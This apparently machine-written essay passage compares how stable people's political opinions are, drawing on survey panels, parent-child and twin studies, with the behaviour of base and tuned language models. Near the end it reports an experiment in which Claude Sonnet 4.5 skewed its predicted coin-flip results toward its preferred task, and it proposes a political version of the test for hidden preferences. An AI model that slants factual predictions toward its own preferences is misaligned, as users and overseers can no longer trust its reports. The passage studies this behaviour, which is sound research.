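When a person has nine of the ten reasons in mind, those in favor always outnumber those against, so the person gives the same answer every time without having learned any new reasons. The mixture formula differs here, because a base model doesn't weigh its possible authors' arguments against each other and settle on the stronger case unless it is writing as an author who does.

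The theory also predicts that people who think about politics a lot will have more stable opinions, because they have more considerations available. They did have more considerations in the 1987 study, where the most politically aware fifth made an average of 4.7 remarks about government services when asked what came to mind, compared with 2.3 for the least aware fifth.

Zaller and Feldman ran that study to find out whether people are ambivalent. Interviewers questioned 457 people in May, and 360 of them again in June, about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half the participants described what came to mind before they answered, and about 75% of these showed some sign of conflict on each issue. The other half explained their answers afterwards, and 36% to 48% showed conflict. The balance of a person's remarks correlated with their answer at about 0.4 when the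 remarks came before the answer and 0.7 or more when they came after it. The higher figure may be partly because people were justifying an answer they had already given. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

If people change their answers because different considerations come to mind, prompting the same considerations before both questions should make their answers more stable. Jenke and King tried this with five different opening questions and found almost no effect. But their test may not suit the theory well, because a table describing two candidates already supplies most of the considerations a person needs, whereas a question about the size of government supplies very few.

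On real issues, an earlier question can greatly change how people answer a later one. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question probably reminded them of a principle they already held, that both sides should be treated fairly. Earlier text also affects a base model's answers, but usually by changing the model's estimate of who is writing.

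### Parents, genes and early adulthood

Parents are the first people whose political views most children hear, but children adopt fewer of those views than one might expect. In 1965, a University of Michigan team interviewed 1,669 students in their last year of high school at 97 American schools, along with at least one parent of 94% of them. Jennings and Niemi (1966), in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*, compared each student with that parent using tau-b, a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement in rank and 0 for no relationship. (Two years later they published the research as *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child*.)

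| Subject | Correlation between parent and child |
|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.47 |
| Federal government's role in integrating schools | 0.34 |
| Prayers in schools | 0.29 |
| Letting an elected Communist take office | 0.13 |
| Allowing speeches against churches and religion | 0.05 |

Party preference was the clear exception to the generally weak agreement between students and their parents. About 59% of students gave the same answer as their parent when the choices were Democrat, Republican and independent, and only 7% supported the opposite party. If the researchers had matched students with parents at random, the figures would have been about 35% and 22%. Jennings and Niemi suggest that children learn less from their parents about abstract subjects like free speech for atheists because parents give few hints about their views, and many don't have stable views themselves.

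Even these correlations may overstate what parents teach, because a parent and child also share a neighborhood, a church and an income. On the other hand, the study surveyed the students at 17 or 18, and some may have grown more like their parents later. It also left out young people who had dropped out of school, about a quarter of the age group.

The students and parents also rated eight groups, including Catholics, labor unions and big business, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings of the two generations differed by only 2.2 points, yet the correlations between parents' and their own children's ratings ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. A generation can therefore hold much the same mix of attitudes as the previous one even when children's attitudes are only weakly related to their own parents'. Similarly, a model trained on the writing of a whole population could learn the mix accurately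 without learning anything about how one person comes to hold a particular combination of views.

Researchers returned to the same families in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and by 1997 the original students had children old enough to interview. In 2009, Jennings, Stoker and Bowers reported that children more often took on their parents' views when politics mattered a great deal in the family and the parents gave consistent cues. The 1966 paper had found no such effect of political interest. According to *Passing political views to the next generation*, an article from the data archive ICPSR, Clinton Jenkins found in the same data that parents with consistently liberal or conservative views were significantly more likely to pass them on. Waight and colleagues expect consistency to have a similar effect in training text.

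Children inherit genes from their parents as well as hearing their opinions, and twin studies try to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their upbringing to the same degree, any extra similarity between identical twins must be genetic. The simplest estimate is

genetic share = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation).

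Suppose identical twins' views on taxes correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. Genes would then account for 40% of the variation. The shared environment would account for another 20%, because the two shares must add up to the identical twins' correlation of 0.6.

*Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes* (2009) used this approach to examine how genetic and environmental influences on political attitudes change with age. Family and other shared surroundings had an important influence in adolescence. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early 20s among people who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable throughout adult life.

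Critics mostly dispute the assumption about upbringing. Identical twins may spend more time together than fraternal twins, share more friends and get more similar treatment from other people, which could make their politics more alike. If this added 0.1 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the true genetic share would be 20%, half the estimate. On the other hand, people tend to marry others with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the method assumes and so lowers the estimate. Genes could affect temperament, and temperament could affect which arguments a person finds appealing, so even a correct estimate would not mean that there is a gene for an opinion on taxes.

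A base model has no counterpart to this inheritance, because it starts training with random weights, which contain no leanings.

The change in the early 20s fits the older idea of impressionable years, which holds that people are most open to new political views in late adolescence and early adulthood. Krosnick and Alwin tested this in 1989 using American election panels from the 1950s to 1980, comparing the stability of attitudes across age groups after correcting for measurement error. Their results supported the idea that openness to change drops soon after early adulthood and then stays low, but not the rival idea that people become steadily more resistant throughout their lives. The oldest people gave less consistent answers, which Krosnick and Alwin attributed to random error rather than changes in attitude.

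In 2020, Kiley and Vaisey asked whether adults who change a survey answer have changed their minds. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. If people actively update their views, a changed answer should usually persist into the third interview. If they have settled dispositions, it should tend to return to where it was before. For most of the attitudes they studied, settled dispositions explained the answers better. This agrees with Converse's discovery that people's first answers predict their third answers as well as their second answers do, but it supports a more favorable view of the public. A person's answers can vary around a point that hardly moves for years. The pattern doesn't show whether that point is a true attitude that surveys measure badly, as Achen thought, or the balance of a fixed stock of considerations.

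The timing of exposure seems to affect people and models differently. What people encounter at 50 usually changes their politics less than what they encountered at 20. Someone who reads a persuasive book late in life already has a party, friends and decades of earlier arguments, and judges the book in light of them. In a base model, Tice and colleagues found that text added near the end of training changed answers the most. Each new batch of training text adjusts the model's weights, whether or not it is consistent with earlier batches.

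### One life and a corpus

People and base models differ most clearly in where disagreement is found. Suppose the public is split 60/40 on a policy and 23% of people switch when they answer again, as in Jenke and King's experiments. A base model that perfectly reproduced the 60/40 split would switch 48% of the time, because the one model contains all of the public's disagreement and each new sample can come from either side. People switch less because many supporters are supporters on most days, so much of the disagreement is between people.

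Tuned models, by contrast, are too consistent, at least when they imitate survey respondents. Jenke and King had Anthropic's Claude simulate 1,500 people who matched their human participants in age, race, income, party and other characteristics. The simulated people gave much more stable answers than the humans did on the same survey. A researcher who wants human levels of inconsistency would therefore probably get too much from a base model given no description of a respondent and too little from a tuned model given one.

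People also choose much of what they read, and many prefer sources that agree with them. They may also reject the opposing arguments they do encounter. Freeder and colleagues describe Zaller's 1992 theory that people may accept only those messages from politicians that suit their existing loyalties. The considerations they collect would then mostly favor one side, and any sample of them would give the same answer. A base model can't skip a document in its training data or discount its author. Developers filter the text, but what remains still contains both sides of most arguments.

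Belonging to a group may be what turns knowledge of politics into stable opinions. Large base models can probably predict which positions go together better than most voters can. People who know which positions go together tend to have very stable views, but mainly if they agree with their own party. A Republican who knows what Republicans think about taxes has a reason to adopt that view and keep it. A base model belongs to neither party, so it has no basis for favoring either one's view until the prompt suggests who is writing.

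People also face social pressure not to contradict themselves. A politician who reverses a position has to explain it to voters, and people who hear someone argue for a tax and later against it will point out the contradiction. The experiment with communist reporters may show this pressure, because people who had just demanded access for American reporters would have looked unfair if they refused the same to Russians. Training never compares one document that a base model generates with another, so it doesn't penalize the model for arguing both sides in separate runs.

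Memory of earlier answers probably explains less of people's consistency in surveys than one might think. The participants who chose twice between the same candidates apparently did not remember the first occasion, yet 77% made the same choice. People may remember their attitude rather than what they said about it. Psychologists whom Zaller and Feldman cite argue that people often recall a judgment they formed long ago but not their reasons for it. A person who decided at 25 that unions do more harm than good can repeat that conclusion at 60 after forgetting every fact that supported it. A base model has no record of its earlier answers and no conclusion of its own to return to.

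Personal interests have a less consistent effect. In the 1987 study, Black participants had more to say than white ones about aid to minorities, and government employees had slightly more to say about government services, but unemployed people had no more to say than others about guaranteed jobs. Converse had found that opinions were most stable on policies that plainly affected jobs or a visible group, and less stable on remote subjects such as foreign aid. A base model can write as a worker who fears losing a job, but it has no job itself, so self-interest wouldn't make its opinions on unemployment steadier than its opinions on foreign aid. If they are steadier, it is probably because the people who wrote about unemployment agreed with each other more.

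Some of these differences disappear when a prompt supplies context that a person would get from their own life. A long document by one author gives a base model a group, a record of past statements and perhaps a set of interests, which should make its answers more coherent. But unlike a person, who keeps these from one conversation to the next, a base model loses them when the document ends.

### Hidden opinions and private views

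A tuned model that declines to take sides looks somewhat like a person who keeps quiet about politics at work. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. This can go further than silence, as when a person praises a government they privately hate.

Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions such as those of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprise almost everyone. Ten people may all oppose a government but differ in how many others must speak out before they will. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on. The first person speaks, which brings in the second, and soon all ten are protesting. If the second person had needed two others instead of one, the first would have protested alone. Public opinion can therefore differ greatly between two groups whose private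 opinions are almost identical.

People and tuned models both respond to what others reward. Post-training makes answers that raters dislike less probable, just as disapproval makes some remarks less common at work. In both cases, a small change in circumstances can also produce a very different public answer. For example, a tuned model may refuse to choose in one format and take a side in another.

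But preference falsification requires a private preference that differs from the public one, and even people don't always have one. If Zaller and Feldman are right, someone who avoids giving an opinion on government services may have only a few conflicting thoughts to conceal. Kuran's account applies best to matters people have thought about and feel strongly about, such as whether they want to live under a dictatorship.

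Researchers can look for a person's private view by removing the pressure to hide it. They can promise anonymity or use a list experiment. In a list experiment, one group reports how many harmless statements on a list they agree with, and another group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and none of them has had to admit it. The method assumes that people know their own views and will count them truthfully when it is safe.

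A person who speaks freely after years of caution usually reveals one position. Šekrst found that a tuned model without its chat template behaves much more like a base model, so removing the pressure from a tuned model uncovers a range of positions rather than a single hidden view.

A base model usually expresses a wider range of opinions than the tuned model does, but no single one could be the view of a private self that post-training then hid. Where a base model already leaned slightly left, as Llama 3.1 70B did on one voter survey, post-training strengthened that leaning rather than hiding it.

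The partisan information that Tam's probe found inside a tuned model isn't a hidden opinion either, because a model can recognize a position without holding it. Evidence of a private view would have to show the model consistently favoring the same side where its public role doesn't call for an opinion.

The coin-flip experiment that Marks and colleagues describe comes close to such a test. While continuing a user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the result that led to its preferred task, and its base version showed no such bias. But the choice was between a probability problem and a harmful request, and Claude is not reticent about which of those it prefers.

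A political version would be easy to set up. The message could describe a town council tossing a coin to choose between a rent cap and a tax cut for landlords. Researchers could swap heads and tails in half the trials and repeat the test with several other pairs of policies. If a tuned model that gives balanced replies about rent control kept predicting the toss that led to the rent cap, that would resemble a private political preference. If its predictions stayed near 50%, a hidden preference would be less likely.
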